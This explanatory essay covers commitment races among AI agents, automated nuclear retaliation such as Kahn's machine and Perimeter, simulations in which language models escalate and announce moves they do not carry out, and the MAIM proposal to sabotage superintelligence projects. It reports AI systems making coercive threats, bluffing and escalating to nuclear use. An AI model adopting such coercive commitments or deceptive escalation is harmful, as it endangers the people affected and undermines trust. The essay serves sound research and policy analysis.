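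It seems a system could avoid the danger by making its commitment revocable. It could demand 60 per cent but drop that demand if it found that the other had made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a system might reject this idea because an opponent that knew about the exception could exploit it by making a high demand.

In the example with 100 to divide, suppose two parties that both drop their demands then split the sum equally.

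| | The other's demand is revocable | The other's demand is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Own demand is revocable | 50 | 40 |
| Own demand is firm | 60 | −L |

The payoffs are the same as before, except that a revocable demand replaces no commitment. A revocable demand does better against an opponent that hasn't committed at all, because it can still get 60. If the opponent can choose to be firm, the parties are playing the original game again.

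The exception is a simple *conditional commitment*, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. A reader suggested that agents could avoid ignorant commitments by including enough such conditions. Kokotajlo replied that an agent would still have to decide which conditions to include, and might take a very long time to find the right ones. While thinking, it might also realise that some opponent would threaten it whatever it did. If it was a coward in his sense, it would add an exception for that opponent, and so give in.

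### When it helps to be predictable

In a contest of commitments, a party can have the advantage because its opponent can predict it. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and both know that one can perfectly predict what the other will do. If the predictable party binds itself to take 60, the predictor foresees this and accepts 40. If the predictable party doesn't bind itself, the predictor foresees that too and takes 60, so the predictable party commits.

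A predictable party that commits risks a clash if the predictor wrongly expects it not to. If the only loss from a clash is the deal itself, committing is still worthwhile when the predictor is right more than about 71 per cent of the time. That threshold rises to about 98 per cent if a clash would mean a loss of 950. Being predictable is therefore much less useful for threatening a catastrophe, unless the prediction is extremely accurate.

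*Unobserved Offers Bargaining* studies a related problem, in which one party makes a claim and the other sees it only imperfectly. Conflict can occur even though each knows exactly what the other wants, and it becomes more likely the less clearly the responder sees the claim. When both make claims, each party benefits from having its own claims seen precisely and seeing the other's less precisely. In repeated dealings, they can avoid conflict as long as both can see the evidence about what was claimed. If only the responder can see it, there may be no way to deter aggressive claims.

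A party can also avoid finding out what the other has done. One reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold can defeat an opponent who throws out his steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel, because the other wouldn't know. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is also a commitment, since the driver binds himself to act on what he already believes and hopes the other will see this and adjust. Two blindfolded drivers may still crash if each expects the other to swerve.

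### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought commitment races happen only between agents who act "like idiots" when they meet an opponent that seems committed. His answer was the graded refusal described earlier, under which an opponent gains nothing by committing first.

Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said this was why he had limited his argument to consequentialists. A consequentialist, in his sense, doesn't refuse a greedy demand when accepting would be better for it. He expected agents that deserve to be called rational to handle such cases safely, but he was less confident about the AI systems people will build. Experts asked today to explain rationality would mostly offer theories that are consequentialist in this sense. An AI system could be built on such a theory, or pick it up early in its development, and be caught in a race before it was wise enough to change.

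Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was more pessimistic than either. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and wasn't sure it had a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general method. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve.

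In his post, Kokotajlo also answers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He thinks AI systems could make devastating commitments much more easily, by changing their own code, and could more easily prove that they had made them. Some might be harder to retaliate against than any person, or care less about their reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no government to stop them.

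Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments for acting immediately, and so would never become dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it. A reader also argued that binding oneself is a serious disadvantage in an uncertain world, so an agent able to do it would be far more reluctant to do so than people are to swear oaths. Kokotajlo accepted that agents would weigh this, but argued that the race would still make them commit sooner than is collectively best.

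Others doubt that the problem matters much, because a strong party can take what it wants from a weak one. One reader thought blackmail would be important only between parties of similar strength, or if destroying was much easier than creating. Kokotajlo replied that agents might still find commitments worth making, whatever else their power let them do. Nuclear weapons have already made destruction much easier than creation, and let a country with a small army do enormous harm to one with a large army.

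The most detailed attempt at a solution is *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human. The post argues that agents have no real need to hurry. An agent needs to commit before it looks at other agents' commitments, but it can put off looking for as long as it likes and use that time to choose a moderate demand and a moderate punishment.

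For example, suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and neither knows what the other will demand. Each asks for 51 per cent and is willing to leave the other 49. Each agent destroys anything the other gets above 49 per cent, plus a further half a per cent for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so a small overlap in their demands wastes only 6 per cent of the pie. Without the extra punishment, an agent could ask for 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone who wanted only 30. If it met someone who wanted 51 instead, it would still get 49, as much as it could have got from that opponent by asking for less.

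The method works much less well for larger disagreements. By the same arithmetic, two demands for 60 per cent would leave each agent with 20 per cent, and two demands for two-thirds would destroy the entire pie. The method also requires a punishment that the agents can make as small as they like, such as destroying half a per cent of the pie, and nobody can be sure of keeping a nuclear war that small.

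Within days, the post's author found what he called a "potentially fatal flaw". Suppose an agent's policy makes an exception and gives in to any opponent that had already bound itself not to back down, without knowing that the exception existed. The exception saves the agent from disaster, and it can't encourage anyone to bind themselves, because it excludes opponents that knew about it. So it seems that every agent should add it. But if they all do, the agents that bound themselves early and in ignorance will win, and agents will again race to commit first. The author now makes only the weaker claim that his method could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

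A commenter had defended the solution differently. If an agent makes itself unable to back down, refusing its demand can still punish its earlier decision to do so, provided it could foresee the refusal at the time. The author came to think this argument might be better than his own. But it still requires the agent to have correctly foreseen how others would respond, and an agent that committed in a hurry may not have.

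In later comments on his own post, Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic. He argued that an agent that understands the race has a reason to stop being a consequentialist, because consequentialists are easy to exploit. Real agents would probably also start with learned or evolved defences, as people do. If enough agents have such defences, aggressive commitments will mostly lead to damaging fights, and others may join forces against an agent that makes them. He noted that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. He thought AI systems no better at this than people would most likely squabble, perhaps fight now and then, and eventually set up a stable government. He still considered the risk unacceptably high and made the problem one of his main priorities.

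As with refusal policies, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that an opponent may have decided not to respond to these defences. Kokotajlo agreed, though both expected such opponents to be rare. Dai worried that if AI systems learn how to bargain from people, or leave the decisions to people, they may be no better at it than we are. They may do worse, because some of the threats they face could be unlike anything in human experience.

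## Does handing a threat to a machine make it safer or more dangerous?

A threat of disaster is hard to believe if a person would have to decide whether to carry it out. A government can make the threat more believable by building a machine that carries it out according to a fixed rule, whatever the consequences. An enemy then can't hope that the government will back down, but the government can't call off the threat even if the alarm turns out to be false.

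### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND Corporation strategist Herman Kahn imagined a computer wired to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the earth. If anyone attacked the United States, the computer would set off the bombs, and nobody could stop it. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn wanted to dramatise the flaw in the common view that any nuclear war would be total and automatic. The Linda Hall Library points out that Kahn rejected the machine as a deterrent, which people often forget.

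According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. A doomsday machine is frightening and inexorable. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, he granted that it would give deterrence the best chance of working, with the least risk of accident or miscalculation. He still called it "totally unsatisfactory", because a single failure would kill too many people and give no one a chance to intervene.

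A machine that makes nuclear war less likely may not make people safer if it also makes war deadlier. Suppose, using invented figures, that without the machine there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. With the machine, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the war kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8 million a year in both cases, but the machine adds a risk of extinction.

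Kahn considered letting leaders control the machine, but thought it would still not be controllable enough. He doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. Control also brings back the problem the machine was supposed to solve, because an enemy can hope that a leader who is able to switch it off will do so.

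### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a less extreme system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand". According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a protected bunker.

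Perimeter left at least two decisions to people, since somebody had to switch it on and an official in the bunker had to launch. In this respect it was closer to the British letters of last resort than to Kahn's machine. The official could have refused, but he would have been under great pressure to launch, with evidence of nuclear explosions, no word from Moscow and very little time. Russia may still have some form of the system in service.

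The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and most people outside the country learned of it only in 1993, when the American researcher Bruce Blair described it. A secret machine can't deter, because an enemy that has never heard of it will act as if it didn't exist. In the opening threat game, a target that bound itself without the threatener's knowledge lost 100 and gained nothing from the commitment.

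Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, later gave a different reason for building it. A leader who fears that a first strike will kill him before he can respond may launch as soon as he gets a warning. If he knows that his forces can retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. On this account, Perimeter could reduce the danger of war even though the Americans didn't know about it. This is plausible, but Yarynich had a reason to defend the system, and we don't know of any crisis in which Soviet leaders waited because they had Perimeter.

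To deter an enemy with such a machine, a government would have to announce it and convince the enemy that it was switched on. Showing how the machine worked would be the most convincing proof, but it might also reveal how to disable or deceive it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that hackers might try to block retaliation, or to start a war between two countries they disliked.

### What a false alarm would cost

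On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to judge the report. He decided that it was a computer error and did not pass it on as a real attack. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he would have expected a real first strike to involve many more. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

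Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so we can't be sure he prevented a war. But a machine programmed to retaliate on that warning would have started one. Perimeter would not have, because it was designed to detect explosions on Soviet soil. Waiting for explosions is much safer, but a government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may not want to wait.

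When real attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even if the detectors are good. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of attack each year and the detectors never miss one, but they give a false alarm in 12 per cent of years. An alarm then has only about an 8 per cent chance of being real. If a machine has automatic checks that catch 95 per cent of the false alarms, there is still a 0.6 per cent chance each year that it will launch in response to one.

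Suppose an enemy who knows about this machine is half as likely to attack. The table compares the yearly risks, counting only the false launches that the machine adds.

| Who controls retaliation | Chance of attack | Added chance of false launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0% | – | 1.0% |
| A machine the enemy knows about | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| A machine the enemy doesn't know about | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

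The machine that the enemy knows about prevents half of the attacks, but the total risk rises. More than half of the wars would begin with a false launch. If the enemy built a similar machine in response, the risk from false launches alone would be about 1.2 per cent a year.

In this example, the machine reduces the risk only if it adds less than a 0.5 per cent chance of false launch. The limit would be stricter if deterrence already worked well. If the chance of attack were only 0.1 per cent and the machine halved it, the machine would have to add less than 0.05 per cent. Engineers would also find it hard to prove that a machine was this reliable. They would need about 600 years of operation without a false launch to be reasonably confident that the chance of one was below 0.5 per cent a year. They could run simulations instead, but only of the faults they had thought of, and the false alarm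 in 1983 came from an unexpected reflection of sunlight.

The machine has a greater advantage if people make mistakes that it would avoid. Suppose that human control carries a 0.3 per cent chance of mistaken launch each year, and the machine eliminates this. The total under human control is then 1.3 per cent, and the machine reduces it to 1.1. Supporters of automation argue that fast or stealthy weapons leave leaders so little time that they may decide badly or die before they can decide. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for this reason that the United States needs its own "dead hand", according to a later article in War on the Rocks.

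Schwartz and Horowitz give several reasons to expect automated systems to fail. Faulty flight-control software caused fatal crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market soon recovered, but a city can't recover in the same way from a nuclear strike. Systems that learn from examples also have very few examples of nuclear war to learn from. Putting a person in charge of the final decision may not help much if he has learned to trust the computer. An officer in Petrov's position today might assume that a modern system was right.

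### Are automated threats more believable?

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that an automated threat deters better than one that leaves the decision to a person. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in three survey experiments in Britain, first reported in *Out of the Loop Again*.

Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin warns that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his troops. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, it also confirmed that the system was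 switched on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, asked 800 members of the public how likely Russia was to launch a nuclear strike if NATO crossed Putin's line. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of participants supported crossing it, depending on the version they read.

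For the second experiment, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might let someone override it. About 1,060 people took part. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read two versions of a threat by Putin, one automated and one not, in random order. Support for crossing Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, but the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. This is puzzling, because automation was supposed to make targets back down by making them believe the threat.

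| Participants | Was the automated threat more believable? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 members of parliament | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a computer, which is harder to bargain with than a person. The MPs may also have thought voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to an unfamiliar machine. Either explanation could be right, but neither would make automation a dependable way to get concessions, because the new threat would become familiar and a government could always find another excuse for backing down.

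In the first experiment, automation also raised the expected chance of an *accidental* Russian strike by more than 13 points. Such a strike might happen even if NATO stayed behind the line. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might encourage a target to give in, but giving in makes sense only if it reduces the danger. Automation raised the expected danger of crossing the line by about 12 points and the danger of not crossing it by about 13, so on average NATO had no more to gain by yielding than before. People may have expected Russia to switch the machine off once NATO yielded. They may also have reacted to how frightening the situation was without comparing the two risks.

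The experiments also leave out one of the hardest problems for a government making such a threat, which is convincing the target that the machine is on. In the survey's scenario, participants learned this from their own intelligence services. A real target might suspect a bluff. If it believed the threat, it might try to sabotage the machine or attack it first, but the survey offered neither option.

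Schwartz and Horowitz write that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control of nuclear decisions, but Russia has not. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes an American law that calls for keeping a person involved, and an agreement in late 2024 between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. But other countries can't easily inspect a nuclear power's software, and a government would be most tempted to break its promise during a crisis. The promises may do more to stop governments from gradually automating these decisions in peacetime.

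### Language models in a simulated crisis

Kahn's machine binds its owner because it follows a fixed rule. But a *large language model*, an AI system that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text, generates a new answer each time someone consults it, and it may back down, bluff or escalate. A government that put one in charge of a threat would be delegating the decision without committing itself to any particular response.

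In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London examined how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash behaved in a simulated nuclear crisis. He says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He studied them because governments are already exploring their use in analysis and advice. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had reported in 2024 that several earlier models tended to escalate in simpler wargames.

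In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. Both models chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive choice usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made them more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

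The models differed in how closely they followed their announcements. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at the lower levels, but at the higher levels it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Gemini often described its unpredictability as an advantage, in line with the madman theory, but it won only four of its 12 games against the other two models, while Claude won eight of its 12.

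Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude only 34, but their success rates were almost the same.

This measure probably understates how well the threats worked as deterrence. Payne counts a threat as a failure if the opponent stayed at the same level, but a threat meant to prevent further escalation has succeeded if the opponent stays there. We also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, because if they did so after 27 per cent of those turns too, the threats may have achieved nothing.

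Accounts of the simulation give different figures for how opponents reacted to nuclear moves. Payne's main analysis covers 268 moves at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of these, and after 18 per cent of those ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. An appendix counts only 28 moves at or above a limited strike, and opponents de-escalated after four of them, or 14 per cent. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives the 25 per cent figure for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons intended for the battlefield. By every count, opponents usually held firm or escalated in return.

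The widely quoted figure of 95 per cent also has two meanings in the paper. It is the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and the share in which Payne says at least one side used tactical ones. The count of tactical use seems to include every move ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of those moves are threats to attack cities, so models may have used nuclear weapons in fewer than 95 per cent of games.

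All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, but no model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In a real crisis, a government might also mistake a machine's false launch for a deliberate one.

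### Deadlines and the price of losing

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. In nine games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. GPT-5.2 was cautious in these and lost all four it played against the other models. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 won six of the eight it played, and in all eight it made at least one move that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. Claude won all six of the games without deadlines that it played against the other models, but only two of six with deadlines.

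In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 then chose several nuclear strikes at once. When a game has a deadline, an opponent that has learned to rely on a player's restraint can be caught off guard near the end. The deadline also changes the incentives, because a player about to lose everything has no later turns to protect. A government that expected to fall if it lost a war might reason the same way.

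Payne admits that he can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios, which were often more desperate. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they read that when the alternative was the nation's destruction, "all options must be considered". The models used nuclear weapons more often after reading this, as one would expect.

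No model ever chose any of the eight concession options. Payne suggests that their training may have made escalation easier for them than surrender, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring could also explain much of this. In the opening threat game, a threatener who carries out the threat loses 50, so one who has a choice backs down. In the simulation, a nuclear strike wore down both sides' forces but often gained territory, and the models had no population whose deaths counted against their score, so a player trying only to win had little reason to concede.

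Claude and GPT-5.2 each played one game against a copy of itself, and the results suggest that credibility alone is a poor guide to whether a game will escalate. In both games, the players rated each other as highly credible. Claude and its copy reached the nuclear options by the fourth turn, and one of them won on the seventh. GPT-5.2 and its copy played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Two games are weak evidence, but one simple explanation is that Claude's opponent expected it to escalate and GPT-5.2's opponent expected it not to.

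### The instructions or the training?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a wargame by Dustin League and William Dawson in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The players could set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, they made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

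League and Dawson suggest that the players escalated because of what the game asked them to do, not because of a general tendency in the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, leaving out both the set goals and the list of moves. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue, in a passage that League and Dawson quote, that the models learned from writing about nuclear strategy that is full of coercion and deterrence, with much less about how to calm a crisis. This is plausible, since strategists have published a great deal about how to make threats. Successful diplomacy often leaves a thinner record, as it did with Kennedy's private promise about the missiles in Turkey.

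Neither explanation accounts for everything that Payne found. The game's goals can't be all that matters, because models facing the same rules behaved differently. In a scenario where both sides were warned that they would lose their allies if they showed weakness, GPT-5.2 and its copy never went beyond nuclear signals, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. Training alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 changed so much when it faced a deadline. Training probably shapes what a model does with a goal, while the game determines which goals are worth pursuing. A proper test would give the same models the same crisis many times, changing only the goal or only the list of moves.

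Other simulations have produced less dramatic results. In those reported in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, the models usually kept nuclear use limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and further bargaining after severe damage, and decisive victories were rare. Even a limited nuclear strike would be a disaster, though, and no real leader could be sure that it would stay limited.

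### Asking the same question five times

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports a much larger test of how language models answer questions about nuclear policy. The American AI company built the test with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and eight models gave about 380,000 responses. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use, but the models could still influence those people's advice.

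When the models had to recommend how far to escalate a conflict, some chose an escalatory nuclear option about 23 per cent of the time and others only 8 per cent. They recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference between the countries might reflect how the models' training data describes North Korea, as Panda and Reddie's explanation would suggest, but the two countries also have very different choices in a war. Scale AI says the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

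Adding sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike changed how often a model chose a nuclear option by at most about eight percentage points, and the change was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. Payne's deadlines seem to have mattered far more, perhaps because they changed the rules for winning as well as the wording. The benchmark also had no opponent to respond to the models, so it shows what they recommend but not how they would handle a threat over several turns.

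The most important result for bargaining is that the models often gave different answers to the same question. Scale AI asked each escalation question five times, and on average a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. The figure was 72 per cent for the most consistent model and 25 per cent for the least. An enemy that knew which model a government used and exactly what the government had asked it would often still be unable to predict what the model would recommend.

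Such unpredictability might help a government that wanted to frighten an opponent with a risk that nobody fully controlled. But the opponent would also have to believe that conceding would make it safe, which is harder to believe when the government's adviser may change its answer for no reason. The government also couldn't be sure that the advice it received in a crisis would match the advice it had tested beforehand.

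## Can a threat stop a rival from building something that endangers everyone?

In the cases so far, carrying out the threat would cause the disaster. A government can also threaten a rival to prevent a disaster. If the rival is building something that might kill everyone, or let the rival dominate everyone else, the government can threaten to wreck the project before it is complete.

The best-known recent proposal of this kind concerns superintelligent AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argue that the first state to build such an AI could, if it kept control of it, develop weapons that overwhelmed everyone else, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If the state lost control, the AI might kill everyone. The other major powers would be in danger either way, so they would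 sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has little reason to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

### From spying to missiles

The clearest example in *Superintelligence Strategy* of an act that should trigger sabotage is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. The paper imagines 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, their owner would make a decade's progress in a year.

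A worried rival would begin by spying on the developers' messages, phones and buildings. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to steal the model, corrupt its training data or make the chips fail more often. Developers might mistake the damage for bad luck, since large training runs often go wrong anyway. If the project continued, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

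They propose several ways to keep this from growing into a war. States should explain in advance what they would respond to and how, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a wider attack. They should build big data centres away from cities, keep advanced chips from reckless governments and terrorists, and let inspectors confirm that ordinary AI services aren't a cover for recursive self-improvement. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They intend the standoff to last only until states have better ways to check each other's projects.

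### Would anyone carry it out?

In the opening threat game, carrying out the threat lost the threatener 50 and gained it nothing. Sabotage, by contrast, may remove the danger. If a state would sabotage the project even if it had made no threat, it is giving what Schelling called a warning, and it doesn't need to bind itself to follow through.

Whether a state would do this depends on how dangerous it thinks the project is. Suppose the state would lose 1,000 if the project ruined it. The table gives invented figures for three kinds of attack, with the risk of retaliation included in the attacker's losses.

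| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Share of the danger removed | Better than doing nothing if the chance of ruin is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 10 | 20% | 5% |
| Open cyberattack | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| Missile strike | 300 | 80% | 37.5% |

A state that put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent would try covert sabotage but nothing more severe, and a rival that knew this could ignore its threats to launch missiles. A state choosing between missiles and an open cyberattack would prefer missiles only if it put the chance of ruin above about 67 per cent.

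Governments agree about what a nuclear warhead would do to a city, but not about what superintelligent AI would do. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, give several reasons to doubt that the first state to build it would dominate the world. AI might improve gradually, a trailing state might steal the leader's model, and nuclear forces might survive anything the AI could do to them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They also think intelligence agencies already understand the stakes, and note that these agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. However, a government may be unwilling to order an attack that its agencies have prepared.

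The target can make threats too. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would commit to massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm understandings about where the limits are. If China had meanwhile committed to sabotage, the two countries' commitments would be incompatible.

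Each side could also believe it was defending itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description fits the bid for dominance better. In the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers disagreed in the same way about the missiles and the blockade.

### A line that moves

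AI takes over AI research gradually, whereas a missile launch is a single event. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes such small steps that none seems to justify a response. Suppose each improvement in a rival's AI adds one percentage point to the chance of ruin. According to the table, an open cyberattack becomes worthwhile once that chance exceeds 20 per cent. But if one government thinks the danger started at zero and the other thinks it started at 10 per cent, they will expect the attack ten steps apart, and the builder may cross the threshold without knowing it.

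Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down its power grid. They add that if all other communication failed, a state could use mild sabotage to signal to the builder that it had gone too far. But an attack on a power grid is a poor comparison, because a state has to go out of its way to carry one out. AI companies improve their systems every day for ordinary commercial reasons, and they can't tell from a vague threat which improvements to give up.

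Each state must also be able to tell when a rival has crossed the line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, but says they would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and was able to sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests.

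As with warnings of nuclear attack, most reports of a recursion would be false if recursions were rare. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a recursion, and spies recognise 90 per cent of these but raise a false alarm about 10 per cent of the others. Only about a third of the projects they report would be recursions. If inspections cut the false alarms to 1 per cent, that share would rise to about 83 per cent.

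*Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand such inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state would be threatening to punish something it couldn't see without the inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but states have reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

A demand for inspections is also compellence, since the rival has to do something new. Telling a rival not to begin a recursion is deterrence, but telling it to halt one that has begun is compellence. When the forbidden act is gradual, a threat can change from deterrence to compellence without anybody noticing. By the time a government is sure a recursion is under way, it needs its rival to shut down a project the rival has paid for and may be close to finishing.

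Abecassis thinks a recursion might move too fast for anyone to recognise it and respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years to reach superintelligence. If it did prove too fast, they would draw the line earlier. Abecassis would draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could see these more easily than a recursion, but drawing the line there would make the world wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

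### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its project, which is roughly the most it could lose by defying the threat.

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the builder if it succeeds and costs 20 to attempt. If sabotage only destroys the project, the builder should go ahead unless the chance of sabotage succeeding is above 80 per cent. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be that reliable. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has also seen simulated crises in which people played the American and Chinese governments. Sabotage slowed both countries' projects but stopped neither, though he acknowledges that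 the sample is small.

The threatener can make up for unreliable sabotage by adding a punishment. If the builder would lose a further 60 whenever sabotage succeeded, a 50 per cent chance of success would be enough to deter the builder. But the punishment would have to hit something other than the project, and Abecassis warns that hitting other targets is much more likely to escalate than attacking the project alone.

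Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. If rivals reserve their worst sabotage for recursions, the builder has a reason to choose a less dangerous method. It must also spend money on protection instead of research, and if it fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions. This claim is weaker than the claim that fear of sabotage will stop states from trying to build superintelligence, and it is easier to believe. The exception is the point about fortification, because a state might fortify a harmless project simply because it feared sabotage.

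### Hiding and hurrying

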